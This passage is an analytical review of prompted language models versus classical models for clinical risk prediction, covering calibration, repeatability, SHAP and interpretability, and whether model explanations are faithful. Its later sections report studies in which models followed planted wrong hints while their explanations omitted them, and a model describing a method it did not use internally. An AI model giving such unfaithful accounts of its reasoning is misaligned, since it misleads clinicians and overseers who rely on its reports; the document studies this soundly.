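The researchers did not measure calibration, and they warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration, but the counts allow a rough check. Every flagged patient had a predicted risk of at least 50%, so in a calibrated model at least half of them would die. With zero-shot prompting, 35% died. Of the 149 patients above the best threshold for zero-shot prompting, 44% died, although their written risks were all about 86% or more. The written risks are plainly too high to use as risk estimates. The prompt's wording may be partly why, because it asked for a probability representing the "relative" likelihood of death, which is not clearly a request for an absolute risk.

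The number of false alarms also depended heavily on the prompt. Across the four versions, the AUROC only ranged from 0.861 to 0.874, but the number of survivors flagged ranged from 115 to 216. A hospital that reworded its prompt could therefore nearly double its false alarms with little change in the AUROC. Few-shot prompting flagged the most survivors. All the solved cases in that prompt were patients who had died, which probably raised the predicted risks, so the comparison can't show what a balanced set of examples would do. Even without few-shot prompting, adding an instruction to reason step by step cut the number of flagged survivors from 154 to 123.

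Another weakness in the design is that the researchers submitted all 435 patients in a single batch, once per prompt, so one patient's estimate may have depended on who else was in the list. A doctor would normally ask about one patient at a time and could get different estimates.

The study also asked GPT-5.3 Instant to rank the 18 variables by importance and compared its rankings with the SHAP ranking for XGBoost. The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order. Only the highest, for few-shot prompting, was statistically significant (p = 0.049). GPT-5.3 Instant ranked the motor part of the coma score high, but it was near the bottom of the SHAP ranking. Medical knowledge supports a high position, but the other parts of the coma score may already have given XGBoost most of the same information. With 18 variables and one ranking per prompt, the comparison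 is too small to show more than partial agreement.

### Calibration in other studies

The Brier scores Brown and colleagues reported can't isolate calibration. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined calibration separately on a large set of tabular prediction tasks. The models often ranked cases well but gave inaccurate absolute probabilities. These probabilities still helped separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, especially on tasks where the model ranked cases well. A hospital could use them to decide which cases a doctor should assess without the model.

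Some prompted risks have been much closer to the observed rates. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) tested a language model on a complication that can follow a burst aneurysm in the brain. A calibrated model has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. At three stages of the illness, the intercepts were −0.04, −0.24 and −0.35, and the slopes were between 0.81 and 0.97. Only the last intercept was clearly different from 0.

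This result is a modest exception to premise 2. Judging by the study's figures, about 30% of the patients had the complication. Predicting 30% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.21, and the language model scored between 0.18 and 0.19. Medical texts often put the rate of this complication at around 30%, which may be why the model came so close to the right level.

Training on local outcomes doesn't guarantee calibration either. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (2026) compared four models at predicting which students would screen positive for depression. XGBoost was the best calibrated, with a calibration intercept of 0.25, followed by prompted GPT (−0.95), prompted Gemini (−1.21) and logistic regression (−1.39). Logistic regression still ranked the students by risk slightly better than GPT or Gemini did. Its intercept means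 that a student with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of about 20%. Giving extra weight to the rarer outcome during training can cause such overestimates.

A trained model for appendicitis in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.982 but a calibration slope of only 0.513, so a predicted risk of 95% corresponded to a true risk of about 81%. Classical models have an advantage here because their developers already have the labelled records needed to detect and correct such errors.

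### Whether the same patient gets the same number

A trained classical model returns the same risk whenever it receives the same inputs. A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Jang and colleagues drew ten responses from gpt-oss-120b about one intensive care patient. One response listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another listed only signs of stabilization and predicted survival.

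Li and Li (2026) tested how repeatable DeepSeek-V4-Flash's predictions were for 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis. They ran the model three times on the same interview records and imaging reports to predict each patient's symptom score and X-ray grade six months later. The correlations between runs were 0.982 and 0.965, but the runs agreed exactly for only 35 patients (31.5%) in one comparison and 7 (6.3%) in the other.

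Both findings can be true because the intraclass correlation is high whenever scores vary much more between patients than between runs. If three patients score 20, 40 and 60 in one run and 21, 38 and 61 in the next, the correlation is nearly perfect, yet no patient has the same score twice. Exact agreement is a strict measure because it counts a gap of one point the same as a gap of thirty. Small gaps hardly affect a ranking, but they matter for a patient near a threshold of, say, 10%, who might be at 9% in one run and 11% in the next.

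Predictions can be highly correlated between runs and still be inaccurate. DeepSeek's average error on the symptom score was between 5.9 and 6.6 points, compared with 3.9 for a rheumatologist. Assuming that nothing would change in six months gave an average error of 5.4.

Developers can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token each time, as Bigan and Dufour did with GPT-4o. They can also run the prompt many times and use the share of answers that predict death as the risk estimate. In a test by Jang and colleagues, this ranked patients better than a single written probability only with about 30 or more responses per patient, which multiplies the computing required.

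Changes of model version are harder for a hospital to control. The brain hemorrhage study used the ChatGPT website, which did not show the exact model version, so nobody can repeat the experiment precisely. Jang and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce an earlier method that relied on ChatGPT to describe clinical variables, because the original version was no longer available. Bigan and Dufour requested a dated version of GPT-4o, which guards against silent updates for as long as the provider offers it. A hospital can keep its own copy of an open-weight model indefinitely.

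### Recalibration on local outcomes

The main reply to premise 2 is that a hospital can correct the numbers. The simplest method, Platt scaling, is a logistic regression with a single predictor, the language model's own risk:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the risk predicted by the language model and q is the corrected risk. The software picks a and b to fit the outcomes of past local patients. Suppose the language model gives the 70-year-old woman with sepsis a risk of 60%, and fitting to the unit's records gives a = −1.8 and b = 1. The log-odds of 60% are 0.4, so the corrected log-odds are −1.4, a risk of 20%. A predicted risk of 90% becomes 60%. As long as b is positive, the correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

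The method uses only the probability that the language model returns, so it also works on closed commercial models. *CURA* (2026) describes a more complex correction that requires access to the model itself.

Platt scaling on 50 labelled admissions reduced MedJev's ECE for death from 0.286 to about 0.03. This is a modest result, because predicting zero risk for everyone would give an ECE of 0.026 at a death rate of 2.6%, and 50 such admissions contain only about one death. With 200 admissions, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the patient outcomes. Lee and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.007 for death after recalibration, which is a real improvement. The number of deaths in the sample matters as much as its size. In a unit where 20% of patients die, 200 past patients would include about 40 deaths.

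Recalibrating on very small samples can make decisions worse. Bigan and Dufour recalibrated their language models on the same 10 to 50 patients they used as in-context examples. Platt scaling improved the Brier score but confined the predictions to a narrow range, around 50% for stomach cancer. It also lowered the net benefit for stomach cancer and leukemia, compared with the uncorrected probabilities. Net benefit is the true positives minus the weighted false positives, and at the 10% threshold each false positive counts for a ninth of a true positive. Beta calibration, a more flexible method, did better on average, but its results varied widely with the patients sampled.

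Recalibration also can't separate patients who received the same written probability or remove differences between runs. A correction for one task may be wrong for another. When Lee and colleagues fitted a correction to exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112. A hospital would therefore need a separate correction for each outcome and would have to recheck it after any change to the prompt or model version.

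The hospital could use the labelled patients to train a classical model instead of prompting a language model. In Lee and colleagues' study, the number of patients needed to match MedJev's AUROC depended on the outcome. XGBoost needed about 100 for one measure of emergency admission and about 200 for another. For readmission, the classical models needed about 1,000. For death, they still had a lower AUROC with 1,000, probably because 1,000 admissions included only 20 to 30 deaths. Prompting with recalibration is therefore most useful when the outcome is rare and the language model already ranks patients well.

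## What makes a classical model interpretable, and where that stops

Premise 3 is that people can inspect classical models but not language models. Whether people can inspect a classical model depends on the model and on what "interpretable" means, because researchers use the word in three senses.

In the strict sense, a model is interpretable if a person can read all of it and work out, step by step, the risk it would predict from any patient's values. In a looser sense, a model is interpretable if a single prediction can be explained, for example with a chart of which values raised the 70-year-old woman's risk and by how much. Some people mean only that they know how the developers built and tested the model, such as whose records they used, how they handled missing values and how well it predicted at other hospitals. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations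 in Medical AI*, call these facts "institutional explanations", a term from Theunissen and Browning.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. The company that owns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, keeps the formula secret, but the model is probably simple enough to read, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A hospital's boosted trees can be unreadable even if their training and testing are fully documented.

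Mixing up these meanings leads to odd claims. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents language models as a solution to the "weak interpretability" of traditional models, even though two of its four traditional models were a logistic regression and a decision tree. The language models added a written rationale for each prediction, which is at best an explanation in the looser sense.

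### A logistic regression, line by line

Take an invented model for death in intensive care:

log-odds = −5 + 0.04 × age + 1.2 (if on vasopressors) + 0.9 (if pupils are unreactive)

Vasopressors are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, and pupils that don't react to light can be a sign of brain injury. For a 70-year-old who is on vasopressors and has unreactive pupils, the sum is −5 + 2.8 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.1, which gives a risk of 47.5%. For a 70-year-old who has unreactive pupils but is not on vasopressors, the sum is −1.3 and the risk is 21.4%. This calculation is the whole model, so anyone with a calculator can check any prediction.

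Doctors usually see such coefficients as odds ratios. Here e to the power 1.2 is about 3.3, so vasopressors multiply the odds of death by 3.3 for every patient, but the change in risk varies. The risk for a 40-year-old with reactive pupils roughly triples, from 3.2% to 10.0%, an increase of about 7 percentage points. The 70-year-old's risk only a little more than doubles, but it rises by 26 points.

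Doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so the coefficient mostly reflects how sick those patients are, not the effect of the drug. The 21.4% is the risk of a different patient who doesn't need vasopressors, not the risk the first patient would have if a nurse stopped the infusion.

A reader can also see what the equation leaves out. It has no term for advanced cancer, so a doctor who knows that the patient has it can tell that 47.5% is probably too low. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, noting that many judges may not know it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

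Point scores simplify the arithmetic further, and physicians have designed hundreds of them. Dividing the coefficients by 0.4 and rounding gives 1 point for each full decade of age, 3 for vasopressors and 2 for unreactive pupils. The 70-year-old with both gets 12 points, which converts to −5 + 0.4 × 12 = −0.2, or a probability of 45%. A 79-year-old with the same findings also gets 12 points and 45%, although the original equation gives 56%. Rudin warns that rounding a logistic regression tends to lose accuracy and prefers algorithms that search directly for the best whole-number points, which is a much harder computing problem.

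### Additive models and the asthma rule

A straight line suits some predictors badly. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when it is very low and when it is very high, and one coefficient can't represent both. A generalized additive model replaces each line with a curve:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

A reader can look at the graph of each f separately, and the patient's risk still comes from adding up the values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. Developers can also add terms for pairs of predictors and draw these as heat maps.

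The best-known medical example comes from a mid-1990s project to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). A rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model that used this rule to decide admissions would have sent some of them home.

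The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers rejected them anyway. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but not how to find other problems of the same kind, such as wrongly predicting that pregnancy lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them change the coefficient by hand.

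Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted an additive model with 46 single-variable terms and 10 pairwise terms. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original team had not noticed. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model.

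Finding the error took medical knowledge as well as a readable model, because the asthma graph looks no different from a correct one to someone who doesn't know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error, because the asthma patients there also survived more often. Deleting the asthma term might have lowered the measured accuracy. The pattern is correct as a forecast of who dies under usual care, and it becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses the forecast to change that care.

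Some of the other graphs have features that readers can't explain from the graph alone. For example, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might change people's insurance and activity, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out an accident of the data. The odd shape of the heart rate graph was easier to explain. The dataset recorded a rate of 0 for 91% of patients, including everyone in the normal range.

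### Why boosted trees need SHAP

A single short decision tree is readable because the path of yes-or-no answers that a patient followed explains the prediction. In a boosted model, each patient follows hundreds of such paths. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, call a list of decision paths unhelpful for such models. Developers instead use SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

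SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. It adds the features, meaning the patient's input values, one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in predicted risk. That change depends on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% to patients with neither of two features, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. For a patient with both, compared with one who has neither, the calculation is:

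| Order of joining | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 20 | 30 |

The two values add up to 50 percentage points, the gap between 10% and 60%. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing a prediction has this property along with two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature whose contribution grows in a revised model never gets less credit than before.

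SHAP values usually compare a patient's prediction with the average prediction for a group of patients, so they depend on which group is chosen. In the invented logistic regression, if the features are independent, the SHAP value for vasopressors on the log-odds scale is 1.2 times the difference between the patient's value (1) and the group's average. For the same patient, model and risk, it is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 if 30% of the group are on vasopressors and 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 if 80% are. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the "average" patient may not resemble any typical patient.

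With many features, the number of possible orders is enormous. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast way to calculate the values exactly for trees, but for most other complex models the software has to estimate them from samples. In a credit-scoring example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs on the same applicant and model produced top-three lists with no feature in common. The exact method for trees avoids differences caused by sampling noise.

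Even an exact SHAP value doesn't show how a feature's effect depends on the patient's other features. A second model could give risks of 10%, 30%, 40% and 60% for the same four kinds of patient. Here A always adds 20 points and B always adds 30, so a patient with both features gets the same SHAP values as before. But without A, the patient's predicted risk would fall from 60% to 40% in the second model and to 30% in the first. A doctor who took A's SHAP value of 20 points as the difference A makes to this patient's predicted risk would therefore be wrong about the first model.

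The cause is an interaction between A and B. In the first model, the two together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra 20 points evenly between them. Lundberg and colleagues offer an extension that reports interactions separately, but a model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features to report.

### The case for readable models and the objections to it

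Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One reason is that explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not describe what produced the prediction. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin adds that there is usually little to gain from a black box, because simple and complex models tend to be about equally accurate on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin would consider banning black boxes wherever an interpretable model does as well.

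The point about faithfulness applies best to explanations that come from a second model built to imitate the first. Rudin's example is a news organization's simple model that imitated COMPAS and used race as a factor. The journalists concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but it may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Exact SHAP values for trees avoid this problem because they are computed from the trees themselves and add up to the real prediction. The two models above show that these values are still too condensed to reveal how a model behaves, which Rudin lists as a separate fault of explanations.

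The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin. The additive model beat boosted trees on pneumonia and was about level with them on readmission within 30 days, scoring 0.783 to their 0.784. Logistic regression scored lower on readmission, at 0.752, but in Wang and colleagues' intensive care data it was close to the tree ensembles on most outcomes. Readable models can take more work to train, though. Caruana and colleagues needed two to three days on a small cluster of computers for their readmission model.

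Lundberg and colleagues dispute the assumption that simple models are easier to interpret. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved. As they did, logistic regression gave weight to irrelevant features, in effect using them to approximate the curve, while boosted trees did so less. Someone who understood the regression equation would still wrongly conclude that those features affected the outcome. This is a good argument against fitting a straight line to a curved effect, but an additive model can fit the curve and remain readable.

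Ghassemi and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021, as reported in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people examine a model's behavior over many patients, but argues that for one patient, the user usually can't judge whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images. A highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't show what the model detected there, whereas a highlighted glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can assess it.

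The asthma case supports both sides. A SHAP chart for a pneumonia patient with asthma would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and an attentive doctor might object. But such charts often list only the largest contributions, and asthma might not be among them. The pattern would be much harder to miss in a plot of asthma's SHAP values over thousands of patients, which is the use Ghassemi's group accepts.

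Users can also miss errors in models they can read. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, mentions an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. Ghassemi advised using transparency for audits, in which specialists look for a model's flaws and biases.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on practical grounds. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and an explanation can help in the same way if it lets a doctor predict how the risk would change with different inputs. They cite a study in which explanations improved this ability. But SHAP values mislead about such changes when features interact, as A and B do, so the defense is strongest for models with weak interactions.

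### Correlated inputs and conflicting explanations

Many hospital measurements rise and fall together, which causes problems for every kind of explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that including the same feature twice can change the SHAP values of other features. Suppose the hospital also records B under a second name, C, and the calculation treats knowing either one as knowing both. In the first model above, with risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the SHAP value of A rises from 20 to 23.3 points, while B and C get 13.3 each. A is now the most important feature, although no patient's predicted risk has changed.

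The alternative is to vary each feature independently, which creates impossible patients. For example, the software might combine one patient's height and weight with another's body mass index. The model's training data included no such patients, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither approach is satisfactory.

Correlated inputs can make even a readable model's coefficients hard to interpret. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. If the two are almost perfectly correlated and on the same scale, a logistic regression with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1 predicts nearly as well as one with 0.1 and 0.5. A reader can describe either equation correctly, but its coefficients don't show that one measurement matters more.

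In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can simultaneously match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable inputs then tie, and the ranking describes the whole group of models instead of the one the hospital runs. The theorem means that a hospital should not treat "creatinine is the top predictor" as a medical finding, although the ranking may still be accurate for the model it came from. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that different types of model can also get different SHAP explanations even when their predictions agree.

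Different explanation methods also disagree about the same model. The usual alternative to SHAP is LIME, which makes small changes to one patient's record, measures how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, 86% of the responses either described an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations, such as picking a favorite method, or said that the respondent had no way of choosing. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, so hospital staff might answer differently.

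Medical studies differ widely on how closely explanation methods agree. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME gave the same top three features. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, which is close to no correlation.

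*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared the top five features that SHAP and LIME identified for five types of model. The two methods shared an average of 4 features for random forest. They agreed least on logistic regression, with an average of 2.5, even though its coefficients can be read without either method.

Two methods can disagree without either being broken. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods calculate different quantities, so their results need not match. It recommends checking that two methods use the same model output and the same comparison group before treating a difference as a real conflict. A data scientist can check this, but a doctor who sees one bar chart beside a risk of 47.5% can't tell which quantity it shows or whether another method would have put different bars at the top.

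### Which classical models qualify

The number of inputs matters as much as the type of model. Caruana and colleagues built a readmission model with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. For a patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top four terms all counted hospital visits over overlapping periods. Such an explanation is exact but incomplete, because the contributions of all the terms add up to the risk and only six are shown. An expert looking for another asthma rule would have thousands of graphs to check, and sorting them by importance could put a dangerous rule that affects few patients far down the list.

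Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, reject any sharp line between interpretable models and the rest, because how easily people understand a model varies by degree. They are right that no exact number of terms marks the boundary, but the differences are still large:

| Classical model | Can a person read the whole model? | Explanation of one prediction |
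|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression or point score with about ten named inputs | Yes | Add up the terms |
| Short decision tree | Yes | Follow the path |
| Additive model with a few dozen graphs | Yes, with time and medical knowledge | Add up the values from the graphs |
| Logistic regression or additive model with thousands of terms | Not in practice | Add up the terms, though most readers will see only the largest |
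| Logistic regression on a language model's embeddings | No | The terms add up, but the inputs have no clinical meaning |
| Random forest or boosted trees | No | SHAP values, which hide interactions |

Only the models in the first three rows are interpretable in the strict sense. Whether or not a model is interpretable, outsiders can learn how it was built and tested only from what its developers publish.

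The first half of premise 3 therefore holds for some classical models but not for the tree ensembles that were the most accurate in many of the comparisons. No single model has both the accuracy of XGBoost and the readability of a four-line equation, so a critic of prompting needs a readable model that is accurate enough by itself. Wang and colleagues' logistic regression was about as accurate as the tree ensembles, but it would need a much shorter list of inputs before a doctor could read it.

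## Whether a language model's explanation shows why it predicted

The other half of premise 3 is that people cannot inspect a language model, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a doctor reads a four-line equation. But a language model can generate reasons for its answer, which an equation can't. If the 70-year-old woman with sepsis gets a risk of 30%, the team can ask why, and the output might list her age, her lactate of 4 mmol/L and her need for a ventilator. This self-explanation would answer the objection if those facts had produced the 30%.

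Suppose the woman's age, her lactate and the ventilator had produced only part of her predicted risk. Her record also lists her insurance. The model gives her a risk of 30% when that field reads "Medicaid" (the US public program for people on low incomes) and 20% when it reads "private", with everything else unchanged. Both times, it cites the same three factors. Their values are correct and each is a recognized sign of danger, so an experienced doctor would find the explanation convincing. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, because it leaves out a field that changed the risk by ten percentage points. The omission can be found only by changing the insurance field and running the model again, not by reading the explanation more carefully.

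A logistic regression could learn the same pattern, since poorer patients may be sicker when they reach the hospital. But its equation would then include a term for insurance, which readers could see and object to.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. The stated reasons must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them rather than on hidden factors, and the explanation must include every important cause. The fourth condition is that the reasoning should be logically sound, but the paper does not insist on it because an explanation can accurately report bad reasoning. The insurance explanation is incomplete, but the lactate it cites may well have raised the predicted risk, so it could pass a test that checks only whether the cited reasons affected the answer.

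### How convincing clinicians find the explanations

For *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians rate the reasoning of the best language model on each task, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Task | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital, structured data | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, structured data | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
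| Death in the hospital, discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

Most of these ratings are good. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. The highest ratings went to explanations of predicted deaths, but the discharge summary had probably already described those deaths, which makes the predictions easy to justify. Good predictions can evidently come with unconvincing reasons, since the lowest ratings went to explanations of readmission predictions from discharge summaries, a task on which the best model ranked patients well.

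The clinicians also looked for errors in 100 of the explanations. In 17 of the 60 explanations for false alarms, at least one clinician found a factual error, such as a wrong value or a disease the patient did not have. They found no factual errors in the other 40. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flawed logic is the typical fault when a model misses a patient at risk, but their sample contained only one such patient.

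An explanation can contain a factual error and still be faithful. If a model misreads a creatinine value as dangerously high and raises its risk estimate for that reason, an explanation that cites the wrong value accurately reports why the estimate rose, and a doctor can catch the error by checking the record. Checking the record would not reveal a problem in the insurance case, because there is no factual error.

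*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why self-explanations tend to convince people. Developers train language models to write coherent, helpful text, and the models tend to agree with their users. Coherence can also hide differences in quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5 for logical consistency, but their scores for medical accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 4.0.

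### Removing what the explanation cites

Ratings like these measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer. Afolabi and colleagues did this with the same three models and 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

1. The model answers a question and lists up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question.
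2. The researchers replace one quoted phrase with the word "REDACTED".
3. The model answers the altered question.
4. If the answer differs from the original one, the step counts as a cause of that answer.

Only 10% to 12% of the steps passed. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated reasoning often does not drive the answer.

Redundant clues could produce the same result. In the researchers' example, a baby boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The researchers removed the phrase about infections, but the next sentence still mentions his hospital stays for "bacterial infections", so the model lost almost no information. Exam questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and the clues left after one is removed may be enough.

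Even a fully readable model can fail this test. In the logistic regression from the previous section, a 70-year-old on vasopressors with unreactive pupils has a risk of 47.5%. The risk is 21% without the vasopressors, 27% without the unreactive pupils, and about 10% without either. With a decision threshold of 10%, the team would still flag the patient after removing either finding alone, so neither would count as a cause under this test. But each finding added its full weight to the sum, so an explanation that cited both would be faithful. A better test for risk prediction would measure how much the probability changes, not whether the final answer does.

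Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one phrase at a time gives only a lower bound on its influence. When a model had answered correctly, 5% to 11% of the removals made it wrong, but when it had answered wrongly, 14% to 31% of them made it right. The paper treats this result as likely evidence that the explanations are unfaithful. That inference is doubtful, because a phrase whose removal corrects a wrong answer had probably contributed to that answer, so the explanation correctly included it. The higher rates also come from few questions, because each model got only 8 to 14 of the 100 wrong.

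*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. On average, 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

That figure needs a baseline, because language models also change their answers when nothing important has changed. Bolla and colleagues supply one in a separate test, in which they reworded each question three times while trying to keep every clinical detail. Converting both results to the share of changed answers gives:

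| Model | Changed after rewording | Changed after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept the model had cited, so their scores may reflect general instability more than faithfulness. Deletion had a clearer effect on DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, so at least some of the concepts they cited influenced their answers.

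Instability may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Deleting a cited concept changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterward. A simpler explanation is that models are less certain when they are wrong, so any change to the input is more likely to alter the answer, and that on easy questions the remaining clues are enough to reach the correct answer.

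When asked each question ten times, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in 92% of runs on average, but the concepts cited in any two runs overlapped by only 13%. Some of the difference in concepts may be different wording for the same idea. Even so, a doctor who asked twice would often get the same answer with a different list of reasons.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Redundancy matters much less when researchers add a cause instead of removing one. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked a model each exam question, then asked it again with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint is almost certainly the reason, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

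| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | Almost never |

The researchers detected mentions of the hint by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtle ones. But this is unlikely to explain why they found almost none in two models' explanations. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

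This is much better evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal tests because, as in the insurance case, something in the prompt changed the answer and the explanation gave other reasons. Following the hint might be reasonable when a user states the correct answer, but that wouldn't justify leaving the hint out of the explanation.

Clinical notes contain such hints, as when a nurse writes that the family expects the patient to die or a doctor writes that the outlook is poor. A language model could base its risk estimate largely on one of these remarks and then justify the estimate with laboratory values. The team would mistake its own opinion for an independent second opinion.

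Models do not follow every irrelevant cue. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three solved questions in which the correct answer was always option B. The models then wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the new questions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the same cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. A cue that misled older models may therefore not affect newer ones, and a hospital would need to test the model it uses.

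### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, cannot serve as an explanation unless someone verifies it. Of the 1,000 papers on chain of thought they examined, 35 were on medicine, and 14 of those relied on it as an account of what the model had computed. If the written reasoning does not reflect that computation, the central claims of those 14 papers fail.

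They attribute part of the problem to how language models work. A model processes information along many paths at once, but a written explanation has to present one sequence of steps. They describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation, but when the researchers asked for its method, it described the standard one of adding the digits and carrying the one. Several paths can also lead to the same answer, which is another reason why deleting a written step may not change the answer.

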